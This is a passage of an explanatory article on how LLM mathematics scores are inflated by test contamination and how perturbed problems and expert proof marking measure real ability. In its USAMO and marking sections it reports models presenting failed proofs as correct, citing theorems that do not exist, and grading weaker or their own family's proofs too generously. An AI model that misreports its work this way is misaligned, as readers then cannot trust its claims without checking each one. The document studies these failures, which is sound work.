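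The other four words are easy to predict in either case. A variant of the test, Min-k%, therefore averages the loss over only the least probable words. With k = 20, it uses only the fourth word, and the two losses become 0.92 and 4.61.

It is hard to decide how low a loss must be to suggest a leak. The loss is an average over the words of a problem, so it is noisier for short problems. If the words' log probabilities are independent and have a standard deviation of 2, their average has a standard deviation of 0.45 over 20 words and 0.09 over 500. Some problems are also predictable to any model. The integral of x² sin(x) appears in so many textbooks that a low loss is no evidence that the model has seen MIT's 2026 paper. And if the model learned a reworded version of a problem, the original wording may still have a high loss.

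To set a threshold, researchers need two sets of similar texts, one they know the model has seen and one they know it hasn't. They can't get these if the model's developer keeps the training data secret. Using old problems as seen and new ones as unseen is risky, because the test may detect changes in topic or style rather than whether the model has seen the problems. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, checked for this by measuring how well a text's surface features alone predicted whether it was in the training data.

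They also tried a more powerful test on Tulu 3, an open model with published training data. They trained a classifier on the model's internal activity to separate texts it had seen from texts it had not. On two collections of texts, the classifier ranked a random seen text above a random unseen one only 55% and 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An outsider who can see only a commercial model's answers has much less information.

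### What a planted problem is worth

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on text that included up to 3,162 copies of the 5,000-problem MATH test set. Up to ten copies barely changed the score, but about a hundred brought it close to the maximum. The gain disappeared when the researchers changed the problems' wording or numbers.

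For the largest of these models, with 344 million parameters, a hundred copies made up about 2% of the training text. A leak on that scale is hard to imagine for a modern commercial model. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so these results don't show that ten copies are harmless. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, about twenty times larger, evidently learned much of MATH-500 from whatever copies its training text contained.

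Recitation was also fragile, because a single wrong word can make a model depart from a memorised solution. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, and the drop was largest for long solutions.

Wang and colleagues planted problems much later in training and measured the effect on AIME scores. They trained two existing models on a stronger model's worked solutions, with and without solutions to half the questions in each of six benchmarks. The table shows the scores in percent.

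| Model and benchmark | Without planted problems | With planted problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 23.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | 24.8 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, six benchmarks | 38.4 | 47.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 18.3 | 26.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, six benchmarks | 33.3 | 40.7 |

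These gains are large enough to change a ranking, but much smaller than they would be if the models had memorised every planted answer. A model that solves 23.5% of a paper unaided and is given the answers to half the problems should score about 62%, but Qwen scored 32.7%. Training a model on a problem's solution therefore helps much less than giving it the answer.

The effect can be larger in models that already reason well. When Wang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model extensively on benchmark solutions, its score rose from 62.8% to 77.8% on the 2024 AIME and from 44.4% to 64.6% on the 2025 AIME. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, also LADDER's starting model, gained only 5 points on the 2024 exam and 3 on the 2025 exam. These are before-and-after scores, so part of each rise may come from the extra training itself.

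Planting problems in reinforcement learning, where the model never sees a solution, had little effect over a short training period. When trained with planted problems, Qwen averaged 39.7% on the six benchmarks, compared with 40.5% without them.

### Whether the trace survives

Dai and colleagues planted AIME problems to study the trace such problems leave in a model. They split the 150 problems from the 2021 to 2025 contests into a seen group of 120 and an unseen group of 30, and drew 16 problems from each group for each run. They used Tulu 2 7B, an older open model, because the training data of newer models may already include AIME problems.

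They used two methods to measure how well the model's internal activity predicted each next word of the official solutions. A simple classifier trained on that activity shows what information is present, while the model's own output layer shows what information the model uses. Ordinary training on the solutions raised both measures more for seen problems than for unseen ones, and the difference grew with repeated exposure.

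The researchers then applied an existing detection method that uses reinforcement learning to bring out what a model remembers. By the last layer, the output measure for seen problems had gained 0.18 relative to unseen ones. Since the measure uses natural logarithms, the probability of a typical word rose by about 20% relative to unseen problems. The information present in the model had hardly changed, so the method seems to have made an existing memory easier to detect. This part of the study did not measure AIME scores, so it can't show how many points a leaked AIME problem is worth.

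Dai and colleagues did measure accuracy in a separate experiment with MATH-500 problems and Qwen2-7B. They mixed 64 test problems into a pool of 640 for reinforcement learning and kept another 64 out. The reward depended almost entirely on the final answer. Accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the seen problems and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on the unseen ones. The resulting gap of 8.2 points has a 95% interval from 0.8 to 15.9 points, so it is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. More than half of the gap comes from the decline on unseen problems, so it is a poor estimate of how much a leak raises a score.

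The membership tests did not detect this training. After it, the loss ranked a seen problem above an unseen one 49% of the time, no better than guessing. After ordinary training on the solutions, it did so 66% of the time with one pass through the data and 91% with two. The loss measures how familiar the official solution is to the model, and a model rewarded for final answers is never shown that solution. The test can therefore miss leaks of answers alone, even though it easily detects leaked solutions.

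Conversely, a positive membership test doesn't show that a leak affected the result. In experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, a single copy of the MATH test set in the training data made its solutions measurably easier for most models to predict but didn't improve their scores.

Further training can also make contamination harder to detect without removing its benefit. Wang and colleagues continued training their contaminated Qwen model by reinforcement learning on other problems, which made membership tests less accurate. They report that 7.1 points of the inflation remained, but that figure compares the model with a clean one that had not received the same further training. Compared with a clean model that had received it, the contaminated model's advantage was 5.0 points, down from 8.8. Training on large amounts of fresh text may remove more of the benefit, since it diluted the effect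 of the planted copies in the small models of Schaeffer and colleagues.

Another way to look for a leak is to compare a model's results on the original questions with its results on reworded ones. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) tested this method with planted questions and found that the gap between the two results grew with the amount of leaked material. Models trained on the reworded questions showed no gap or a negative one. *CleanScore* (2026) found the expected effect of planted questions in only one of two model families, and notes that such comparisons detect only contamination tied to the wording.

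## Changing the problems

Rewording a question doesn't change its answer, so a model that recognises the question can still answer from memory. Researchers can rule this out by altering the mathematics. If the integrand x² sin(x) becomes x² sin(3x), the answer on MIT's answer sheet is no longer correct, and a model that can only recite it gets the question wrong. In *LADDER*, models practised on such variants, but an evaluator can also use them as a test by measuring how far a model's score falls between the originals and the variants.

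Let s again be the share of the originals that a model would solve unaided, and f the share whose answers it has memorised. If it can solve a share v of the variants, its score falls by

s + f(1 − s) − v = f(1 − s) + (s − v).

When a model scores lower on altered problems than on the originals, part of the drop comes from memory and part from any difference in difficulty. New variable names, or new constants of about the same size, should leave the difficulty almost unchanged, so that the drop measures memory alone. Harder variants mix the two effects. A model that scores 80% on the originals and 60% on the variants might have memorised nothing and found the variants harder, or it might be able to solve 60% of either set and have memorised half the original answers.

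### How one number can spoil an integral

Question 5 on the 2026 qualifier, the integral of 1/(√(x+1) − √(x−1)), is easy because multiplying top and bottom by the sum of the roots leaves only 2 in the denominator. If x+1 becomes x+3, the denominator becomes 4 and the answer is

((x+3)^(3/2) + (x−1)^(3/2)) / 6.

This variant is as easy as the original. Now leave x+1 alone and put a 2 in front of the other x, which gives

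1 / (√(x+1) − √(2x−1)).

The same first step produces (√(x+1) + √(2x−1))/(2 − x). The x no longer cancels, and there are two integrals to do. For the first, let u = √(x+1), so that x = u² − 1 and dx = 2u du. It becomes the integral of 2u²/(3 − u²), which is

G(u) = −2u + √3 · ln|(√3 + u)/(√3 − u)|.

The second, with u = √(2x−1), happens to lead to the same G, so the answer is G(√(x+1)) + G(√(2x−1)). None of this goes beyond a first calculus course, but few contestants would finish it in a minute. A model that solved the original without having memorized it could easily make a mistake here, so its failure would not be evidence of memorization. Both variants differ from the original by a single number, so the size of the edit is a poor guide to the change in difficulty.

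Tang and colleagues sorted problems into five grades of difficulty, and scores fell steeply as the grade rose. A change that moves a problem up two or three grades could therefore reduce a good score to almost nothing, even if the original problem had not leaked.

For AntiderivBench, Piotrowski and Yang deliberately made Integration Bee problems harder by manipulating the original formulas symbolically. Substitution is one general way to do this. If F is an integral of f, then F(g(x)) is an integral of f(g(x))·g′(x) for any suitable g. With g(x) = ln x, for example, question 9's x² sin(x) becomes (ln x)² sin(ln x)/x. The answer to the new problem is already known, and the problem looks quite different from the original, but solving it takes an extra step. Such problems are useful once models solve most of the originals. Because they are harder, though, a lower score on them is expected and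 can't by itself show that a model had memorised the originals.

### Near neighbours of solved integrals

In *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) first showed that small changes to a problem can make a neural integrator fail. They took Lample and Charton's trained network, which was nearly perfect on its own test problems, and gave it slightly changed versions of problems it could solve. The integral of a·cos(bx) is (a/b)·sin(bx). The network integrated 30cos(39x) correctly, but for 17cos(83x) it answered sin(83x)/17. It also failed to integrate 88x⁴², although it could integrate 26x⁴².

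When coefficients were drawn at random from a range covered in training, the network's first answer was wrong for 28% of the cosines and 45.5% of the multiples of x⁴². It made no mistakes on a·ln(bx), where the coefficients only have to be copied into the answer, not divided. When a problem it had already solved was multiplied by a constant, it failed 16% of the time. For the integral of the constant −136, it produced a long expression that simplifies to −128x instead of −136x.

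Leaked answers are a poor explanation for these failures, because Lample and Charton generated the training examples at random and 88x⁴² is no harder to integrate than 26x⁴² for anyone who knows the rule. The network seems to have only partly learned how to divide coefficients. Its 50 best candidates always included a correct answer for the multiples of x⁴², but they did not for about 11% of the cosines. A model can therefore do worse on easy variants because its method is unreliable, even if it has memorised no test answers.

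*On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) includes integrals like these, such as a·cos(bx + c) and a·xⁿ, in a pool of problems chosen to be simple enough for most small open models to solve confidently. Its coefficients are smaller than those of Welleck and colleagues, so it does not repeat their test. Still, a language model can write out the rule and apply it one step at a time, whereas the 2019 network had to produce the answer directly.

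### ASyMOB's 35,368 problems

*ASyMOB* (2026) is the most detailed experiment of this kind on language models and university mathematics. Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer started from 100 "seed" problems, 30 of them integrals and 70 on differential equations, series, limits and hypergeometric functions. They took 55 from existing benchmarks and olympiads and wrote the other 45. Including variants, the 2026 version contains 35,368 problems, about twice as many as the 2025 version.

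Their rule was that a change could make a problem messier but should not require a new method. The rule allows replacing x²eˣ with x²e^(Fx), where F is a constant, because integration by parts still works. It rules out x^(2B)eˣ because the answer then involves the incomplete gamma function, which few calculus students have seen.

One seed asks for the limit, as x approaches 0, of

(2 tan(x/2) / x)^(3/x²).

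For small x, tan(x/2) is about x/2 + x³/24, so the expression in brackets is about 1 + x²/12. Its logarithm is about x²/12. Multiplying that by the exponent 3/x² gives 1/4, so the limit is e^(1/4). The table shows four of this seed's 298 variants.

| Kind of change | What changes in this limit | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols | A multiplies the whole expression, Bx replaces x, C multiplies the exponent | A·e^(C/4) |
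| Numbers | The same, with A = 17, B = 91 and C = 57 | 17·e^(57/4) |
| One large number | 838,310 multiplies the exponent | e^(838310/4) |
| Equivalent form | sin²(−Fx) + cos²(Fx), which equals 1, multiplies the exponent | e^(1/4) |

B drops out of the answers because Bx approaches 0 whenever x does. Repeating the memorised answer e^(1/4) would be wrong after the first three changes but right after the last. Equivalent forms make up about 55% of the whole set, and on those a memorised answer would still be right if the model recognised the problem. The overall fall in score therefore reflects how well a model handles cluttered expressions as well as any reliance on memorised answers. Even replacing each symbol with the number 1, which changes nothing mathematically, lowered scores.

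In the 2025 version, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 96.8% and 97.6% on the seeds and lost about 21% on the changed problems, while the other models lost about 50% on average. These losses are probably percentages of the original score, not percentage points. The difference is small for the two models that started near 100%, but a model that starts at 70% and loses half its score loses 35 points. In the 2026 version, the average over 18 model setups fell by 28 points, from 74.6% on the seeds to 46.8% on the full set.

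Shalyt and colleagues ran five of the models twice, once asking them to use Python and once telling them not to use code. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in the 2026 version.

| Model | Integrals, no code | Integrals, with code | All problems, no code | All problems, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.8 | 62.8 | 78.5 | 69.5 |
| o4-mini | 70.2 | 67.8 | 78.1 | 76.1 |
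| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.5 | 52.2 | 54.9 | 58.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.0 | 41.2 | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| GPT-4o | 17.4 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 35.3 |

The paper's summary is that code helps weaker models and has no effect on advanced ones. That is roughly right for GPT-4o, whose score doubled, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did 9 points worse with code. Running Python does not restore a memorised answer, so given its gain, GPT-4o must have lost many of its points on the variants by failing at algebra and arithmetic that software can do.

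Shalyt and colleagues describe the lead of the best models as an apparent "regime shift", and in the 2025 version they also suggested a move from memorised patterns to genuine understanding. The lead could also have a simpler explanation, because the three leaders, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 (78.3% without code), all write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which makes a few extra steps of simplification easier to handle. All three models date from 2025, so the results show little about the models of late 2026.

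SymPy is a useful control because a computer algebra program can't have memorised an exam. Its success rate also fell, from 100% on the seeds to 39.2% on the changed problems. The 100% overstates its ability, since Shalyt and colleagues had used such software to validate the seeds. Even so, SymPy's score fell by more than 60 points without any memorisation, so a language model's 28-point fall doesn't prove that it had memorised the seeds.

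The researchers left out answers that their software could not translate or check, about 6% of those it extracted. They believe that most untranslatable answers were broken or irrelevant, in which case leaving them out raises the scores slightly. The 35,368 problems come from only 100 seeds, so, as with Qiu's templates, they carry much less information than the same number of unrelated problems. The set is large enough to compare kinds of change precisely, but its narrow error bars do not apply to university mathematics in general.

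### Putnam problems with new names and numbers

Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025), in *Putnam-AXIOM*, applied the same idea to 100 problems from the Putnam Competition. One is to count the points with whole-number coordinates from 0 to 2011 that cannot be the end of a certain kind of spiral. The answer is 10,053. In the variant shown in the paper, 4680 replaces 2011, the variables have new names, and the answer is 23,398.

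Scores fell for 18 of the 21 models, mostly by small amounts. OpenAI's o1-preview went from 51% to 43%, GPT-4o from 30% to 22%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 28% to 27%. The average fall was 4.5 points. The abstract reports a larger fall for o1-preview, 19.6 points from 41.9%, its score on the full collection of 522 problems. That would put its score on the variants at about 22%, but the paper's table lists 43%.

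Only 37 of the 100 variants have new constants. The other 63 have new variable names and wording but the same answer, so a model that recognised the original problem could still give a memorised answer. If memorised answers caused all of o1-preview's 8-point fall, and did so only on the 37 variants with new constants, its score on those would have fallen by about 22 points. The published scores combine the two kinds of variant, so readers can't check this.

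Gulati and colleagues also tested whether the method detects a deliberate leak. They trained a model on the problems until it stopped improving. Its score rose from 23% to 80% on the originals and from 12% to 33% on the variants. The gap grew from 11 points to 47, so a large leak is easy to see. But the 21-point gain on the variants could have come entirely from the 63 whose answers had not changed.

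### Keeping the method or breaking it

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) separates the two kinds of change most clearly. Twelve doctoral students wrote two altered versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. The simple version kept the original method of solution, while the hard version changed the text just as little but made that method fail. Both versions had a new answer. The table shows percentage scores for seven of the 18 models.

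| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.1 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

The simple changes barely lowered the best models' scores. Where scores did fall, the source of the problems explains why. Of the 279 problems, 164 come from the training part of MATH and 115 from the test part. Averaged over all 18 models, the simple changes lowered scores by 4.2 points on the training problems and by only 0.1 on the test problems. MetaMath, the extreme case, fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on training problems and rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on test problems.

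Comparing the falls in score on the two parts gives better evidence of memorization than a single fall does. If the new constants made the problems slightly harder, they should have done so in both parts, so the comparison removes that effect. Researchers can make the same comparison with any problems that a model has probably seen and similar ones that it probably hasn't, as long as they make the same kind of changes to both groups.

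Every model scored lower on the problems with hard changes, by between about 5 and 32 points. Huang and colleagues chose these changes to require deeper mathematics, so some drop was inevitable. To find out how much of it came from memorisation, they read 20 wrong answers from each of two models, and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to that cause. With only 20 answers, the true share for o1-mini could easily be anywhere from 19% to 64%.

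The judgment itself is debatable. One original problem chooses three of ten people at a round table at random and asks for the probability that they are sitting next to each other. There are 120 possible groups, ten of them consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a given order, and the second must sit next to both the first and the third. There are 720 ordered choices. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, with the neighbours in either order, which makes 20 favourable choices and a probability of 1/36. Claude reasoned that all three must sit together and answered 1/12. It may have been repeating a memorised solution, but a student who had never seen the original could make the same mistake. Claude also got the problem right in half of 20 repeated attempts, so it was not limited to the old answer.

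### The objection that the method is still the same

Balunovic and colleagues preferred new contests for MathArena partly because a changed problem can usually be solved the same way as the original, so a model that has learned the original still has an advantage. The spiral problem supports their reasoning. If N replaces 2011, the number of excluded points is 5N − 2. A model that had learned a worked solution from the web, including why those points are excluded, would only need to do a line of arithmetic.

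Shalyt and colleagues reply that a model is generalising when it uses what it knows about a seed to solve a variant. This is a good answer to the concern that the model merely recited, but a weaker one if the evaluator wants to know whether the model could have found the method. For example, changing the constants in question 17 of the 2026 qualifier can't show whether a model would have thought of the reflection by itself.

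The hard problems in *MATH-Perturb* address the objection more directly, because the original method no longer solves them. Knowing the original can even hurt performance. When Huang and colleagues put the original problem and its solution in the prompt, some models followed the example without noticing what had changed. However, the new problems no longer match the originals in difficulty, so the fall in score doesn't measure memorization alone.

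## Marking the whole argument

Changing a problem can stop a model from reciting an old answer, but the new score still depends only on final answers, and a model can reach a correct answer through an argument that doesn't prove it. To find out how often this happens, people have to read full solutions. When people read those of early 2025 models, most of the models earned almost no marks, including some that had done very well on the AIME.

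### Right answers without a proof

Problem 5 of the 2025 USAMO asks for all positive whole numbers k such that

(C(n, 0)^k + C(n, 1)^k + … + C(n, n)^k) / (n + 1)

is a whole number for every positive whole number n. With n = 2, the expression is (2 + 2^k)/3, which equals 4/3, 2, 10/3 and 6 for k = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Since powers of 2 leave remainders of 2 and 1 in turn when divided by 3, every odd k fails. The even values look promising. For k = 4, setting n to 3, 4 and 5 gives 41, 362 and 3,542. A solver who now answers "all even k" is right.

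That solver would get full credit in a contest that marks only the final answer, but has proved only the easy half. A single failing value of n rules out the odd k, whereas no number of successful trials can show that an even k works for every n.

Enumeration can work in the same way. In the first 2025 AIME problem, contestants must find the sum of the bases in which 17 divides 97. Someone who tries bases one by one will find 21 and 49, which give the official answer, but without the argument about divisors of 56 they can't know that there are no others. Another shortcut relies on symmetry. If an expression is symmetric in x, y and z, its largest value often occurs where they are equal, and a contestant in a hurry may assume this without checking. These tactics are sensible in an exam that gives credit only for answers, and training that rewards only answers encourages them too.

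### The USAMO in March 2025

For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave models the six USAMO problems within hours of their release and asked for complete proofs. Four people marked the solutions, all of whom had been on a national IMO team or had reached the last stage of selection for one. Because the USAMO doesn't publish a marking scheme, they wrote their own from solutions on the Art of Problem Solving forum, with credit for partial progress. They practised on three problems from 2024. Two of them then marked each solution independently, without knowing which model had written it.

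Each model attempted every problem four times. The first six models averaged between 0.9 and 2.0 points out of 42. Five more models were added later, when the solutions were no longer fully anonymous. The best of these was the May version of DeepSeek-R1, with 12.6 points. The table compares the scores of four of the eleven models with their scores on that year's AIME.

| Model | AIME 2025 (%) | USAMO 2025 (points out of 42) | USAMO 2025 (%) |
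|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 91.7 | 8.0 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5 | 10.3 | 25 |
| o3-mini | 86.7 | 0.9 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January version) | 70.0 | 2.0 | 5 |

o3-mini is the clearest case, because OpenAI released it before either contest. It matched the top 1% of students on the AIME and then earned less than one point in 42 on the exam for which the AIME helps students qualify. Petrov and colleagues count Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models available before the problems were public, but its version label is dated 25 March, a few days after the contest. Dekoninck and colleagues later put the best earlier model at just under 5%.

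USAMO problems are harder than AIME problems and also require proofs, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. Some models might have failed even if only the answer had counted. Problem 3, for example, asks which of two players, Alice or Bob, can force a win. The correct answer is Alice, but o3-mini and most of the other models argued for Bob. A cleaner experiment would have people mark the working behind correct AIME answers.

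But the errors suggest that difficulty was not the only problem. The markers recorded the first serious mistake in each failed solution, and the most common was faulty logic, such as an unjustified step. In one attempt at problem 2, Claude 3.7 showed that one coefficient in a list had to be zero and concluded, "continuing this logic", that they all were. o3-mini often skipped a crucial step by calling it trivial. Other solutions checked a pattern in small cases and asserted that it held in general, as the shortcut in problem 5 does. No model averaged more than 0.3 points out of seven on that problem.

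Some mistakes seemed to come from training on final answers. Many models boxed an answer when the problem asked only for a proof. On problem 5, QwQ found that all even k work, then reasoned that it should give a single whole number and boxed only 2. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to make a different mistake, citing theorems that the markers could not find anywhere. It did so in all four attempts at problem 6.

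Students usually know when they can't solve a problem, but these models almost always presented their attempts as successful. The only exceptions mentioned in the paper are two attempts by o3. Presenting a failed proof as correct is a more serious fault than a low score, because a reader has to check every proof to find the few that are right.

One of the paper's criticisms is less convincing. Nine of the 44 attempts at the geometry problem were correct, and all nine relied on long algebraic calculations with no geometric insight. Petrov and colleagues find this concerning because such methods rarely extend to harder problems. But a correct calculation is a valid proof even if it is inelegant, and these solutions earned full marks.

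### MathArena's marking of the 2025 IMO

In July, Balunovic and colleagues used much the same procedure for the IMO, with anonymous solutions, two independent markers and a marking scheme that the markers had rebuilt themselves. This time each model wrote 32 proofs for each problem and chose one through a knockout tournament in which it judged its own proofs in pairs. The researchers repeated the whole process four times. The table shows the average total and the average points for each problem except 2 and 6, on which no model averaged more than 0.3 points.

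| Model | Total out of 42 | Problem 1 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.0 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| o3 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| o4-mini | 6.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 2.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 2.3 |

The best total was 38% of the marks, three points short of a bronze medal. Gemini 2.5 Pro led the first results, as reported by Epoch AI, and GPT-5 took first place after its release in August. Grok 4 was almost level with GPT-5 on short-answer contests, but here it often submitted little more than an answer.

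The 38% score came from a system that wrote 32 proofs and compared them to choose one. One marker looked through some of the proofs before the choice was made and estimated that, without this selection, the scores would have been below 10%.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35 points on the same problems that month, but the IMO certified only Google's result, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). The two sets of results are compatible because the companies used experimental models that nobody else could run, while Balunovic and colleagues tested publicly available models. The companies may also have used far more computing power on each problem. Stricter marking can't explain much of the difference, because GPT-5 scored zero out of seven on problem 2 in all four runs, while both experimental models solved it completely.

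### The marks of 2026

By the next USAMO, in March 2026, the best public models were writing nearly perfect solutions. The table shows results from Dekoninck and colleagues, with each model's average on MathArena's short-answer problems. Those problems include sets chosen to be especially hard.

| Model | Short-answer problems (%) | USAMO 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3 | 95.2 |
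| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8 | 74.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.1 | 60.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5 | 51.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3 | 47.0 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 66.1 | 44.6 |

GPT-5.5 also scored 97% on both the AIME and HMMT, so it did about as well on proofs as on short answers. (It came out in April, after the contest, but GPT-5.4 was only three percentage points behind.) Most of the other models still had a gap between the two. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were four points apart on short answers and 48 points apart on proofs. The 48-point difference is worth about three complete problems out of six, which is too few to rank the two models with confidence, and Dekoninck and colleagues say that such small contests can only track overall progress.

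At the December 2025 Putnam, the official jury marked six sets of AI solutions. The best came from DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale, an open model running inside a program designed to help it check its own proofs. It scored 86%, or about 103 points out of 120, which would have placed it among the top three contestants. Picking the best of six entries slightly inflates that score. The markers also knew that a machine had written the solutions, though not which one, which could have raised or lowered their marks. *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (Mathematical Association of America, 2026) reports that the highest score among 4,335 students was 110, the average about 10 and the median 2.

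Two companies' systems had perfect scores on the 2026 IMO, and the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) tests other models on the same problems. Its marking rule is unusually strict, giving a proof seven points if it is complete and zero if any necessary step is missing. A model that had not written the proof checked it, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the checks. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems. The weaker models failed problem 3 in all 18 of their runs, but their totals varied with the software that managed their work. GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 points in its developer's own coding agent and 32.0 in the AutoFyn agent. Proof scores, like answer scores, therefore depend on both the model and its software.

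In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) report that a system built on Nvidia's open Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 30 points on the same contest, exactly enough for gold. The system used no tools and wrote, checked and revised its proofs in ordinary language. The researchers have published the solutions, so readers can check the marks against them.

### Proofs that a computer checks

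Lean, the formal language that the IMO had offered companies in 2025, accepts a proof only if every line follows from earlier lines or from results already proved. According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), its system AxiomProver solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam in Lean, eight of them within the exam time. An official proctor sent the problems as each half of the contest began.

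A person still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, because a proof of an easier statement does not solve the original, but this is much less work than reading a long proof. Lean is also stricter than a human marker in some ways, since it rejects a good argument with one small gap and gives no partial credit. Twelve accepted proofs are therefore stronger evidence of valid reasoning than a jury's 86%, but a low score in Lean could mean only that a model is bad at writing Lean.

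### Whether models can mark proofs

Expert marking is slow, so researchers would like models to do it. Petrov and colleagues gave three models their marking scheme and a correct solution to each problem. o3-mini awarded its own proofs 19.5 points out of 42, where human markers had given them 0.9. Claude 3.7's marks were almost as inflated. o4-mini's were closer to the human marks, but it gave the four OpenAI models an average of 8.5 points too many and the other seven 2.8 too many. This looks like favouritism, though the human markers found OpenAI's solutions clearer, which may have made bad arguments harder for o4-mini to spot.

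For the 2026 USAMO, Dekoninck and colleagues had a jury of three models mark the proofs. One model first rewrote every proof in a standard format, so that style would matter less. The three jurors could run code, and if their marks differed by more than a point, they read each other's reasons and marked again. The proof received the lowest of the three marks, because models tend to give marks that are too high. Finally, people reviewed every solution.

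| Author of the proofs | Marks after human review (%) | Jury (%) | GPT-5.4 alone (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 95.8 | 95.2 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 85.7 | 80.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0 | 46.4 | 47.0 | 66.1 | 58.9 |

The jury and GPT-5.4 agreed with the human marks almost exactly, while Gemini and Claude gave weaker proofs far too much credit. But the human reviewers had read the jury's explanations, so their marks were not independent of the jury's. For the two geometry problems, where some proofs ran to pages of algebra, the reviewers assumed that the jurors had found every mistake, so an error that all three jurors missed would have counted as agreement.

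Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, obtained human marks separately and found much weaker agreement. They took correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO and damaged particular steps to produce 48 flawed proofs. Their main measure was

κ = 1 − (sum of squared differences between two sets of marks) / (sum expected if the same marks were paired at random).

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Because the errors are squared, a mark four points off counts sixteen times as much as a mark one point off.

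Two experts reached 0.76. They gave exactly the same mark to only 58% of the proofs and came within a point on 85%. None of the 14 models tested reached 0.70, a common minimum for automatic marking in education, even with the official solution and marking scheme. Without the solution and scheme, the best model reached only 0.53, since a marker then has to solve the problem as well as judge the proof. Three of the four models reported in detail gave, on average, 1.4 to 2.2 points too many out of seven.

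Ospanov and colleagues improved these results by having the model write a defence of each possible mark from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly judge which defence was fairest. For Gemini 3 Pro, κ rose from 0.45 to 0.63, still below the experts.

Differences between the two studies partly explain their apparent disagreement. The planted errors were meant to be subtle, whereas a weak model's failed proof may have an obvious gap and a strong model's proof may have none. GPT-5.4 also had a marking scheme that people had carefully revised, and Dekoninck and colleagues found that small flaws in the scheme's wording often misled the judges. Models are good enough to do a first round of marking under those conditions, but it would be wrong to treat their marks as final on a proof that is almost right, where the marks matter most.

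### How far the gap has closed

On olympiad problems, the leading models now write correct proofs about as reliably as they find correct answers. The evidence includes human-reviewed marks on the USAMO, perfect scores on the IMO and computer-checked proofs on the Putnam, so it doesn't depend on one marking method. Weaker models can still be much better at finding answers than at writing proofs, so a high AIME score alone doesn't show whether a model is good at both.

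Some leading models now also acknowledge failure more often. None of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses to the false statements in the August 2026 edition of BrokenArXiv claimed a proof. Of these, 77 called the statement false and the other 91 said the model couldn't prove it. The models of March 2025 had presented nearly every failed proof as a success.

Research problems are harder to solve and to mark. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a June 2026 test for which paid experts met at Harvard for two days to judge proofs by AI systems. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, as a journal might. Some proofs were so borderline that the best system's score was either six or seven out of ten.

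### What this means for integrals

Marking an indefinite integral doesn't require such a panel, because differentiating a correct answer proves it, whether the solver used substitution, remembered a table or guessed. The 11 indefinite integrals on the 2026 qualifier therefore test only whether a contestant can produce the right function.

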